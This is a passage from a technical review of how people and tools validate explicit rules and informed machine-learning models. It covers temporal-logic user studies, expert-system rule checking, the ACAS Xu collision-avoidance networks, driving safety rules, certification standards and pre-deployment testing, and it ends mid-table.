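Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people judge rules better if they have to produce examples first. The team, which included Siu, used a simpler game in which the robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The rules were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49. Fifty-five adults each judged ten rules, choosing only between "valid" and "invalid".

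A control group judged the rules without drawing anything. The other two groups had to draw paths that satisfied each rule before they could answer. They needed three winning paths to answer "valid", or one losing path to answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a runtime monitor rejected any path that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62 | 20 |
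| Drew paths | 66 | 36 |
| Drew paths, with automatic checking | 67 | 40 |

Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier 45 percent, because participants had two possible answers instead of three. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent but didn't improve accuracy significantly. However, the groups had only about 15 people each after exclusions, so the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point improvement.

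Unlike in 2023, accuracy did not depend significantly on whether the rule was valid or on familiarity with formal methods, although few experts took part. The tendency to approve invalid rules is therefore less certain than the low overall accuracy.

Many participants misread the rules. In the group without automatic checking, 34 percent of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to satisfy. But understanding a rule wasn't enough to judge whether it was valid. When a rule was invalid, people who drew paths that satisfied it were more likely to answer incorrectly. They had probably found winning paths and missed the losing ones. A rule is invalid if even one path that satisfies it loses, so drawing three winning paths doesn't show that the rule is valid.

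One participant used the better strategy of imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rule would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for such cases, and testing lawyers or forensic accountants, who may be better at finding loopholes. They also suggest that software could find the cases. STL can measure the margin by which each path satisfies a rule, so a program could show reviewers paths that only just satisfy it. A longer course might help too, since most of the classroom studies that found strong benefits from this kind of active learning lasted at least a semester.

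People can do much better on a narrower task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants without training in logic used an interface to write and interpret temporal-logic queries describing a simulated car's behaviour. They did both well, though some confused "behind" with "in front of" or ignored constraints. Describing a behaviour is easier than validating a rule, which requires considering every behaviour the rule permits. The participants' success, together with the lack of improvement from English text in 2023, suggests that the notation is a smaller obstacle than having to consider every case.

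### Mistakes in writing rules

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) found that writing rules is harder than reading them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language that describes sequences of steps. The project began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a research talk and the audience, some of whom knew the language, didn't notice.

A two-year study tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers with some experience of linear temporal logic (LTL). The researchers made errors in 15 percent of translations from LTL into English and 28 percent of translations from English into LTL. In two groups of students, the error rates were 23 and 24 percent for translating LTL into English, and 47 percent in both groups for translating English into LTL.

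The most common writing error was to leave out "always". Suppose a drone must start to land one step after its battery runs low, and an engineer writes

battery low → X(landing),

where X means "in the next step". Without G in front, the rule applies only to the first moment. A drone that takes off with a full battery therefore satisfies it whatever happens later. A verifier could correctly prove that the drone obeys the rule, and the drone could still fly until its battery was empty.

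Many people also misunderstood "until". In LTL, "red until green" requires the green light to come on eventually, but 9 of the 11 students in the last round thought that red could stay on forever. Other answers differed from the intended one because the English was ambiguous. For example, some people took "Blue will turn on" to mean that the blue light must be off first, a reading that Greenman and colleagues accept as reasonable. An engineer who writes a formula has to choose one meaning, but may not realise that there were others.

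The students normally used software that could check what their formulas meant, but the instructions in one round allowed them to check only the syntax, so their error rate might be lower in ordinary work. Greenman and colleagues also asked whether a particular sequence of steps satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found that people did well overall but had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula. People in Siu and colleagues' own experiment showed a similar tendency to approve invalid rules.

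### Transparent models and large mistakes

Seeing how a model works might still help people notice when its output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the numbers.

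People who saw a simple model with two features were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its advice more closely on ordinary apartments, although that would have made their estimates more accurate.

One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, even if only one person was likely to live there. People who could see how the model worked corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It came back in the fourth, but only for people who weren't shown a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment.

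However, the researchers had used the model's transparency to design this test. They could see from the figure of $350,000 that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that the fault would have been harder to find in a black box. Transparency therefore helped the researchers, who were looking for faults, but not the participants, who were using the model to price one apartment after another. Engineers who validate a system before deployment are also looking for faults, so the experiment is weaker evidence against readable models than its main result suggests. It also tested only transparency, because every participant used a model fitted to data.

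### No comparison with a purely learned model

None of these studies tested whether people find more faults in an informed model than in a purely learned one. The score of 45 percent shows that people can miss the consequences of rules they can read. It doesn't show that explicit rules make reviewing harder, because reviewers of a neural network could miss just as many losing paths. They have no rules to read and might have to watch sample runs instead. A direct test would be to plant the same faults in both kinds of model and count how many the reviewers find in the same amount of time.

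Some of the difficulty affects both kinds of model, because a purely learned controller also needs a specification, and someone has to judge whether that specification is right.

The tasks were also short and artificial. In the two game experiments, participants worked alone in a single session on a game they had just learned. They had no software to help, apart from the monitor that one group used in 2024, whereas engineers could use simulators and model checkers.

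### What computers can take over

In both games, a computer could check a rule by searching for a path that satisfies the rule but loses, if it had a second formula that defines winning. Hurley and colleagues chose a goal that was easy to define so that every question had an objectively correct answer. For a real robot, the goal might be to "watch out for nearby cyclists". Someone has to turn that into a formula, and then someone has to check that the formula captures what people meant. A third formula could be used to check the second, but someone would then have to check the third in the same way.

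Software can make the judgement easier by showing people what a formula allows. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates examples so that users can see where a formula differs from what they meant and revise it. The paper reports that the tool was useful for its own formulas, even though the people who wrote them had a background in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) has users label example runs instead of writing a formula. For the drone, a useful example would be a flight in which the battery runs low halfway through and the drone keeps flying. The rule without "always" permits this flight and the correct rule forbids it, so the user's answer would reveal the mistake.

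Language models can also write the formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) points out that people without training in formal methods still find it hard to judge whether the formulas are correct. It considers two aids, an explanation from the language model and a timeline generated from the formula. The explanation could repeat the model's mistake, so the timeline is probably safer to rely on.

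People would still have to decide whether the behaviour in each example is acceptable, and notice which requirements are missing. If the engineers forgot about cyclists, none of the examples will include a cyclist. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them.

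## The record of built and certified systems

Engineers have been building systems from explicit knowledge for more than forty years, and some ran long enough to show how their rules held up over time. These histories are case reports, and none of the systems described here had a purely learned counterpart that engineers checked in the same way. The record can therefore show what makes explicit knowledge hard to check, but not whether a learned model would have been harder to check.

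### Checking the rules of expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to new cases. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, found that research on checking AI focused on these wholly explicit systems until the early 1990s.

One of them, ONCOCIN, advised doctors at Stanford on chemotherapy for patients receiving experimental treatments. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a program that searched its rules for four kinds of fault:

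- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation but reach different conclusions.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and reach the same conclusion.
- Subsumption: two rules reach the same conclusion, but one has extra conditions, so the other already covers every case in which it applies.
- Missing rule: a situation requires a conclusion, but no rule supplies one.

The program needs only the rules, so developers could run it before the rest of the system worked. It grouped the rules by what they decide and in which treatment, then listed every combination of conditions within a group. One group of seven rules set the dose of the drug cytoxan. These rules depend on three conditions with two values each, which gives eight combinations:

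| Blood counts | Treatment cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | One | 80 | No fault |
| Low | First | One | 67 and 667 | Redundancy |
| Normal | First | Other | 76 (default) | No fault |
| Low | First | Other | None | Missing rule |
| Normal | Later | One | 82 | No fault |
| Low | Later | One | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| Normal | Later | Other | 76 (default) | No fault |
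| Low | Later | Other | None | Missing rule |

Rules 69 and 600 conflict because rule 69 lowers the dose based on the patient's blood counts and rule 600 doesn't. Two other groups of patients with low counts have no rule. A purely learned model would have output a dose for those patients too, without marking it as a guess. Explicit rules have the advantage of exposing such gaps, although ONCOCIN's developers had no learned model to compare it with.

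The method also has limits. Each extra condition with two values doubles the size of the table. Some combinations may never occur in patients, so a doctor has to decide which gaps matter. The program can check whether the rules give conflicting doses, but not whether 250 milligrams is the right dose.

Later programs looked for more kinds of fault. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes CHECK, which also finds rules that lead back to themselves and conditions that nothing can ever satisfy. But CHECK looked for conflicts between pairs of rules with the same condition, and Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, points out that larger sets of rules can conflict when no pair does. The following rules for a drone have the same structure as his example:

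1. If the wind is strong or visibility is poor, enter cautious mode.
2. If visibility is poor or the battery is low, enter saving mode.
3. In cautious mode, fly above 50 metres.
4. In saving mode, fly below 30 metres.

Rules 3 and 4 have different conditions, so comparing rules in pairs does not reveal a conflict. But poor visibility triggers both modes, which requires the drone to fly above 50 metres and below 30. To find such conflicts, a program can trace each instruction back to the basic conditions that lead to it, then test whether the conditions for two conflicting instructions can be true together. This is a satisfiability problem, so the worst case is again exponential.

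### Why growth made maintenance hard

Rule bases also change. Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to configure the computers it sold. Soloway and colleagues (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, which works out to about 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to modify, and the company was rewriting it in a new rule language.

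A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. It also contains about 40 billion groups of three, and a conflict like the drone's involves four rules. A person who edits one rule can't keep all these interactions in mind.

Knowledge can also be lost when the people who wrote it down leave. *Maintaining an expert system for the Hubble Space Telescope ground support* describes a system that turned astronomers' observing proposals into detailed parameters for scheduling. Each rule was readable, but its effect depended on other rules, and these dependencies became a maintenance issue after the original developer handed the system over.

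One remedy was to divide the rules into groups and require developers to write interface contracts describing every fact that passes between groups. Someone who changes a group then has to understand only that group and the contracts for its inputs and outputs.

Neither history shows whether a learned system would have been easier to maintain, because nobody maintained one for the same job. A developer can retrain a network without reading any rules, but then has to find out what else changed in its behavior.

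### Rushby's review for NASA

Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote his review for NASA when expert systems were moving from research into operation. He distinguished explicit knowledge from rules and was more optimistic about checking the knowledge.

He illustrates what formal reasoning can do with a textbook program for packing groceries. Suppose a bag breaks at 30 pounds. The program counts a bag as full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh up to 4 pounds, and medium and small ones up to 2. A shop with six products allows about 8 × 10⁷⁷ sequences of up to 100 items, so nobody can test them all. But each rule adds one item under a stated condition, so a few short calculations are enough:

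- A bag of large items weighs at most 6 × 4 = 24 pounds.
- A bag of medium items weighs at most 12 × 2 = 24 pounds.
- A bag of small items can reach 30 pounds with the fifteenth item, and the program allows 24.

The third rule is therefore unsafe. The explicit rules make this proof possible, but so do the stated weight limit and the small number of rules.

Larger rule bases rarely had such a clear structure. Rushby compares their rules to assembly language, the low-level instructions for a processor, because both suit the machine better than the person who has to check them. The rule languages also often lacked a precise meaning. For example, "if p, then q" and "if p and r, then not q" can both be true in logic when p is false, but an expert system that applied both rules to a case where p and r are true would assert both q and its opposite.

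He wanted engineers to write down a causal model of the problem and derive the rules from it. As evidence, he cites a small comparison of two systems for diagnosing faults in a satellite's power supply. Developers wrote the first by hand and generated the second from a model of the electrical system.

| | Rules written by hand | Rules generated from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 110 | 75 |
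| Problems found by a rule checker | 7 | 0 |
| Simulated faults diagnosed correctly | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Development time | | Half as long |

The second system was also better suited to review, because reviewers could examine the model as well as the rules. But the perfect score is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that fails on 19 percent of faults would still have a 5 percent chance of passing all 14 tests. The comparison shows that the form of the knowledge matters, but it includes no purely learned system, since both systems used explicit knowledge.

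Rushby reports one comparison of an expert system with models fitted to data. Researchers tested the expert system against linear regression models at forecasting severe hail from radar images. On 453 cases, the expert system's predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with actual severity, and the best regression model, fitted to only 75 cases, reached 0.36. The expert system was slightly more accurate but cost far more to develop, and nobody compared how hard the two were to check.

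His main recommendation for critical applications was to abandon rule-based systems whose rules are not based on a causal model. He also proposed setting separate requirements for how well a system should usually perform and for the worst performance that is ever acceptable. For example, a program that plans aircraft cargo should usually fit in as much as an experienced quartermaster would, but it must never put the aircraft's centre of gravity outside its limits. Only the second requirement needs a proof, and engineers can state it precisely without knowing how to pack an aircraft well. Modern shields use the same separation, guaranteeing safety and leaving performance to the network.

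### ACAS Xu: from a table to neural networks

The aircraft collision avoidance networks that have served as a benchmark for verifiers since 2017 began as an explicit table. ACAS Xu is a system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its developers calculated in advance what each advisory would cost on average in each situation, using a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. The number of situations in each is

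10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 ≈ 90 million.

Each factor is the number of values for one variable: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, the distance between them, two angles and two speeds.

The tables take up too much memory for many aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy reduction, while recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Developers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. The networks total 2.4 megabytes, according to *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021).

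These are informed models, because explicit knowledge produced their training data. There is no comparison group, since all 45 networks learned from the table.

The earlier method of checking the system was to simulate 1.5 million encounters. Even if none failed and the encounters were drawn as they occur in real use, these simulations would show only that fewer than about two encounters in a million go wrong. Katz and colleagues therefore tried to prove requirements for all inputs in stated ranges. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) explains that testers check four of the benchmark's ten requirements on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which gives 186 problems.

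The network failed some requirements. One required it to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when another aircraft was far above or below and the previous advisory was "weak left", but the solver found an input for which it chose something else. Someone had to write this requirement down before the solver could check it, and ten requirements leave most of the system's behaviour unchecked.

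The table allows a more complete check, because it gives the intended advisory for every situation on its grid. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with it. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99 percent of situations where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of situations where its advisory was a turn.

Average agreement can be high despite this weakness. If 95 percent of situations were clear of conflict, the first of the five networks would agree with the table 96 percent of the time while choosing a different advisory in 43 percent of the situations that call for a turn. A different advisory isn't always dangerous, because a weak left turn may also avoid the collision. Katz and colleagues also note that a network can sometimes do better than a table, because it responds smoothly to its inputs while the table jumps from one entry to the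 next. But this can't account for the errors that Boniol and colleagues counted, because they compared the networks with the table only at the table's grid points.

### A network with the table as a backup

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021) presents an attempt by researchers in France to compress the table with neural networks while preserving safety and offering a means of certification. The design keeps part of the table, which Pagetti (2023), who worked on it, describes as a backup for situations in which the networks copy the table poorly.

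Christensen and colleagues explain how it works:

1. Engineers divide the space of situations into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid.
2. For each box, a verifier checks whether every advisory the network can give there is consistent with the table.
3. If the verifier can't confirm this, the engineers store the table's entries for that box in a "safety net".
4. In flight, the system looks in the safety net first. It uses the network only if the current situation isn't there.

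A box that the verifier can't decide takes some extra memory but doesn't weaken the guarantee. The team used a fast approximate method first, then sent the undecided boxes to slower solvers, including the one that Katz and colleagues had built.

In the best configurations, the stored table entries took up only 39 to 162 kilobytes. The networks took up 122 to 218 megabytes, far more than the original 45 networks, but would still fit in the flight computer. The published analysis covered 304,000 boxes, but only for one combination of the two speeds and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each full table has 1,440 such combinations.

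Christensen and colleagues studied the design more systematically on two simplified, open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical advisories. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the points where it was wrong. In the best designs, the networks matched at least 97 percent of the table entries. The network and its stored points together were almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. The full systems cover up to 10,000 times as many situations, so these savings may not carry over.

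This check shows that the output is correct at the grid points but, unlike the boxes, doesn't cover the inputs between them. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network, so that the network receives only a finite set of inputs. At a million cases a second, a computer could check all 450 million situations in the five tables in under eight minutes.

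Explicit knowledge clearly makes checking easier here, but mainly because the table is a complete specification. The network only saves memory, and its training matters much less than the table. Christensen and colleagues note that even a very bad network would be safe with a large enough safety net.

Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without a neural network, using binary decision diagrams, which represent decisions as a series of yes/no tests and store identical parts only once. The order of the tests strongly affects the diagram's size; for one table, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The diagrams store only the chosen advisory, not the tables' cost values for the alternatives. But they give the same advisory as the tables in every situation, and engineers can check a safety property by testing whether the set of situations that violate it is empty. A fully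 explicit model may therefore be both compact and easy to verify when a task starts from a table, though most learned components don't start from one.

An exact copy also reproduces any mistakes in the original. If the developers' model of encounters leaves out a manoeuvre that real aircraft make, the table, the diagram and the hybrid will all give the same wrong response.

### Safety arguments for driving

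Nobody has a table of correct decisions for a car, but some developers have written rules that every decision must obey. Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B.

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes that the front car may brake at up to B at any moment. The car behind may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

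Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 1 second, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. Then

d = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 ≈ 63 metres.

If engineers assume the car behind can also brake at 8, the distance falls to about 30 metres. The formula is exact, but half the safety margin in this example depends on one assumption about braking. A cautious value could make the car leave gaps that other drivers keep filling, and an optimistic one could cause a crash on a wet road.

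The rule does cover sudden braking by the front car, the case in which the cruise controller's proof failed. Mobileye, the developer, claims that a car that follows all the rules will never cause a crash, but this claim is about a mathematical model and depends on correct measurements. If the front car is 55 metres away and the sensors report 65, the system will classify an unsafe distance as safe.

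Engineers can apply such a rule to any planner, including a purely learned one, as long as the software represents the distance and speed of other vehicles somewhere. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, says that its software produces structured intermediate representations of things like the objects around the car and the layout of the road, and that these help it check the car's decisions. Wayve and Tesla rely more on end-to-end learning, in which a network learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions. They claim that this copes better with situations that programmers didn't foresee. Neither claim comes with a test of how much effort the checking takes.

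The safety data don't show which approach is better either. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with human driving. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees led the study. It is good evidence about injuries, but 56.7 million miles are too few to show much about deaths. The study also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers, not with cars that use end-to-end software. Tesla's published crash figures can't fill that gap, because they mostly come from cars with a human supervising and from different roads.

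### Rules that depend on learned perception

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why perception limits what explicit rules can guarantee. Images can be ambiguous, especially at a distance or in fog, and training data contain gaps and labelling errors. Networks can also learn the wrong cue, such as one that relied on snow in the background to distinguish bears from dogs. The report concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that engineers have to design the rest of the system accordingly.

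This applies to the monitors as well. A car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather has to recognise when these conditions end. It can get its position from satellite navigation and a map, but it may need a learned component to recognise fog. If that component misses fog on one foggy trip in 50, the car will sometimes drive outside its operating domain while appearing to satisfy every rule for staying inside it.

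Detecting unfamiliar objects is no more reliable. A network trained to tell cars from lorries learns only the features that separate them. If a new kind of vehicle differs in some other feature, the network may represent it as an ordinary car, and a detector that uses this representation will miss it. The National Academies recommend that a system respond to uncertainty, for example by slowing down until it can identify an object 100 metres ahead. Engineers can write and check that response as an explicit rule, but the rule works only if the network's uncertainty estimates are accurate.

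The report also describes data as the real specification of a learned component. Nobody can collect every combination of camera image and laser scan, so this specification is always incomplete, and safety depends on the network producing sensible outputs for inputs that fall between its training examples. Formal methods can prove robustness to narrow kinds of attack, but the National Academies write that these methods don't scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing. Proofs about large image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition weaken the claim about size, but they were just as narrow.

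### What certifiers accept

Regulators ask whether a system's risk is tolerable for its application, and the standard for commercial jets is very high. The National Academies point out that at the fatality risk of 2022, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Aviation reached this level with rules that require engineers to trace each piece of software to a written requirement, which is difficult to do for a neural network's weights.

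Researchers have fitted machine learning into this process for a few less critical applications, such as reading runway signs, up to level C, the middle of aviation's five assurance levels. Christensen and colleagues write that the usual methods aren't sufficient at the higher levels. In a series of concept papers, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) instead expects developers to bound how far performance can fall on new data, verify the model against its requirements, and show that it behaves stably throughout its operating domain. The agency followed these papers with a first rule proposal on AI trustworthiness in November 2025.

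The industry's own standard, which SAE and EUROCAE are writing jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324, was also unfinished in 2026; in August, Christensen and colleagues described it as forthcoming. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) used the draft work to build a safety argument for the hybrid ACAS Xu design. In that argument, the table is the formal specification, so exact agreement with it counts as complete verification against the requirements. Christensen and colleagues believe that such a design exceeds what EASA asks for, but this is their judgement of a research design and not an EASA decision.

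Standards for other industries follow a similar logic. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on functional safety and AI, divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the required properties.
- Class III: engineers can't identify a sufficient set of methods.

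The classes depend on whether methods for checking the model exist, not on how the model was built. A small decision tree fitted purely to data could qualify for Class I, while a large network trained with a physics penalty could fall into Class III. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for developers to provide a safety argument supported by evidence about the data, the model and its behaviour in use.

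None of these documents lets a developer supply less evidence just because the model contains explicit knowledge. Such knowledge helps indirectly, when it provides a precise specification, as the ACAS Xu table does, or gives the model a form that existing methods can analyse. A soft constraint does neither, so a developer who uses one would have to show by proof or testing what it achieved.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 assessment of gaps in its rules, expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles. If that is right, the Commission's position directly favours explicit knowledge. But Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that develops systems that use learned models to propose actions and validated physics to decide on them, so they have an interest in this reading. The abstract claims that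 nuclear, aviation and national-security guidance "now requires this pattern", but the body of the paper describes the same documents as a mixture of concept papers, a proposed rule, a policy memorandum and an unfinished standard, and acknowledges that they don't form a single certification regime.

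## Procedures for testing informed models before deployment

Certifiers judge the evidence about a finished system, so developers of an informed model still have to test it. They also have to test the knowledge they put into it, preferably first, because a wrong equation can invalidate every later test that relies on it. The next steps are to check whether the model learned the knowledge and then how the whole system behaves. Researchers have tried methods for each step, mostly on small examples.

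### Checking the knowledge

For each equation or rule, testers need to know where it came from, under what conditions it holds and whether the code implements it correctly. Logic software can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone has to check whether the premises are true. Renkhoff and colleagues give an example of a valid argument with a false premise: all animals are birds, all dogs are animals, so all dogs are birds.

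Software can do some of this comparison for large collections of facts. One tool that Renkhoff and colleagues describe searches for trustworthy sources that support a fact and calculates a confidence score. Another attaches dates to facts, because many are true only for a time. For example, a power line's rating is out of date once the operator replaces the cable.

Renkhoff and colleagues suggest that knowledge with only a supporting role may not need complete verification. They cite an image classifier that uses a graph of related concepts to recognise unfamiliar objects. It performed well despite errors in the graph, although its answers became almost random when the graph was random. But this result is about average accuracy, which doesn't show that any particular fact is right. A safety requirement may depend on a single fact, such as the rating of one line.

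Errors can also arise when developers turn a correct fact into code. In *What does AI need to know to drive*, Grundt, Rakow and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated car to stop 2 to 15 metres from an obstacle on dry, wet and icy roads. Tyre grip limits a real car's braking to about 9.8μ metres per second squared, where μ is the friction coefficient. For ice they set μ to 0.2, which gives a limit of about 2. But their published equations add this amount to the braking the controller chooses, which can be up to 7, so the simulated car can brake at about 9 on ice.

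The stopping distance from speed v with braking a is v²/2a. From 30 metres per second on ice, this gives

30² / (2 × 9) = 50 metres in the simulator, and
30² / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 230 metres on a real road.

The tests began 70 to 100 metres from the obstacle, so no real car could have passed them at the speed used. The simulated car later passed every test. Comparing one simulated stop with a hand calculation would have shown that the simulation was unrealistic.

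Grundt and colleagues check whether a rule is consistent with the requirement and the simulated world by having software try to generate a concrete traffic scene that satisfies all three. If it can't, someone has probably written the rule down wrongly or chosen a simulator that lacks a necessary condition, such as rain. This check can't detect the friction error, because the simulator can generate icy scenes.

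### Testing whether the model learned the knowledge

The relevance test that Grundt and colleagues propose starts with a model that fails a requirement. Developers train a new version with the added knowledge, then run three tests:

1. Knowledge infusion: does the new model behave as the knowledge requires?
2. Knowledge preservation: does it still pass every test that the old model passed?
3. Requirement satisfaction: does it pass every test of the original requirement?

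The combination of answers suggests what to do next. Only six combinations are possible, because a model that meets the requirement in every test can't fail a test that the old model passed.

| Follows the knowledge | Keeps old successes | Meets the requirement | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The knowledge is relevant in the tested scenario |
| Yes | Yes | No | The knowledge is insufficient, and irrelevant if the model passes no more tests than before |
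| Yes | No | No | The knowledge may conflict with the requirement or with what the model had learned |
| No | Yes | Yes | The knowledge may contradict itself or what the model had learned |
| No | Yes | No | The knowledge, the model or the training may be inadequate |
| No | No | No | As above, but more training is less likely to help |

In the braking trial, the first agent received only its speed and its distance from the obstacle. It passed on dry roads but hit the obstacle on wet and icy ones. Grundt and colleagues then trained an agent on roads with different amounts of friction and gave it the friction coefficient as an extra input. After fewer than 500,000 training steps, this agent passed more tests than the first but not all. They concluded that it needed more training, and after a million steps it passed every test.

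The interpretations in the table are not conclusive. According to the caption of one plot, the agent failed on dry roads after the shorter training, but according to the text, it still succeeded everywhere it had before. If the caption is right, the result belongs in the last row of the table, where more training is less likely to help, yet more training did help in this case.

The most useful part of the trial tested false explanations. Accident statistics link rear-end collisions with poor visibility, so someone might conclude that a car needs to know the visibility rather than the friction. Grundt and colleagues trained another agent with visibility as the extra input. It passed on icy roads with poor visibility and on dry roads with good visibility, but failed when they swapped the visibility conditions. An agent given the speed of surrounding traffic also failed when they broke the usual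 link between slow traffic and icy roads. Testers who tried only the usual combinations would have approved both agents.

The trial doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of a new sensor reading, because the successful agent, unlike the first, could measure friction. A useful control would be an agent that trains on the same varied roads without receiving the friction value. Grundt and colleagues also report no repeated training runs, so the result may be partly due to chance.

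The procedure shows whether knowledge improved a model's behaviour in the chosen tests, but not whether the model needed all of that knowledge or became easier to check.

### Measuring how much the knowledge helps

A yes/no test of relevance can hide how large the benefit is and how much it depends on the amount of data. Von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage (2023), in *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?*, propose training an informed and a purely data-based model on training sets of increasing size n. If their performance is p_K(n) and p_D(n), the value of the knowledge is the area between the two curves:

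ΔPD = ∫ (p_K(n) − p_D(n)) dn.

Dividing by the largest possible area puts the result on a common scale. Suppose the informed model is 20 percentage points more accurate with 100 examples, and its lead shrinks steadily to zero at 1,100. Its average lead is 10 points, so the normalised value is 0.1.

A single number can also be misleading. If the informed model leads by 20 points with up to 100 training examples but has no lead between 100 and 10,000, the normalised value is only about 0.002, yet a developer with only 50 examples would still gain 20 points. Von Rueden and colleagues therefore also report the gain with the smallest and largest training sets, and how many fewer examples the informed model needs to reach a given performance. They apply these measures to accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on unfamiliar data and conformity with the knowledge.

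They tested the idea on an artificial task with three clusters of points, where the knowledge consisted of typical examples of each cluster. They moved the clusters to control how far the knowledge was from the training data and from the unfamiliar test data. They used six training-set sizes and repeated each experiment ten times. On familiar data, knowledge helped most when it was close to the training data. On unfamiliar data, it helped most when it was close to the new data and far from the training data. Knowledge that repeats the training data therefore does little to prepare a model for new conditions.

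This was a small network on a toy problem, and the measures don't include the effort of checking the model. But testers could plot a proven worst-case violation or the time verification takes instead of accuracy. The area between the curves would then measure the benefit Myne and colleagues had in mind.

### Deriving tests from known relations

Testers often don't know the right answer for a new input, and calculating it with a conventional solver may be slow. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a known answer by comparing the model's outputs for two related inputs. For example, renumbering the buses in a grid doesn't change the grid, so the model should give each generator the same setting as before.

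Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026), in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, test GridSFM-Open this way. GridSFM-Open is a published neural network for AC optimal power flow. When they renumbered the buses of a standard 14-bus grid, one prediction of reactive power, which supports the voltage but supplies no net energy, changed by 0.30 per unit, or 30 megavolt-amperes. This was about 30,000 times the threshold they set for numerical error. Listing the lines in a different order changed a prediction by 0.60 per unit.

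Each relation holds only under certain conditions, and a test run outside them can count a correct answer as an error. The table lists five of the thirteen relations.

| Change to the input | Expected answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the buses | Same settings for the same equipment | None |
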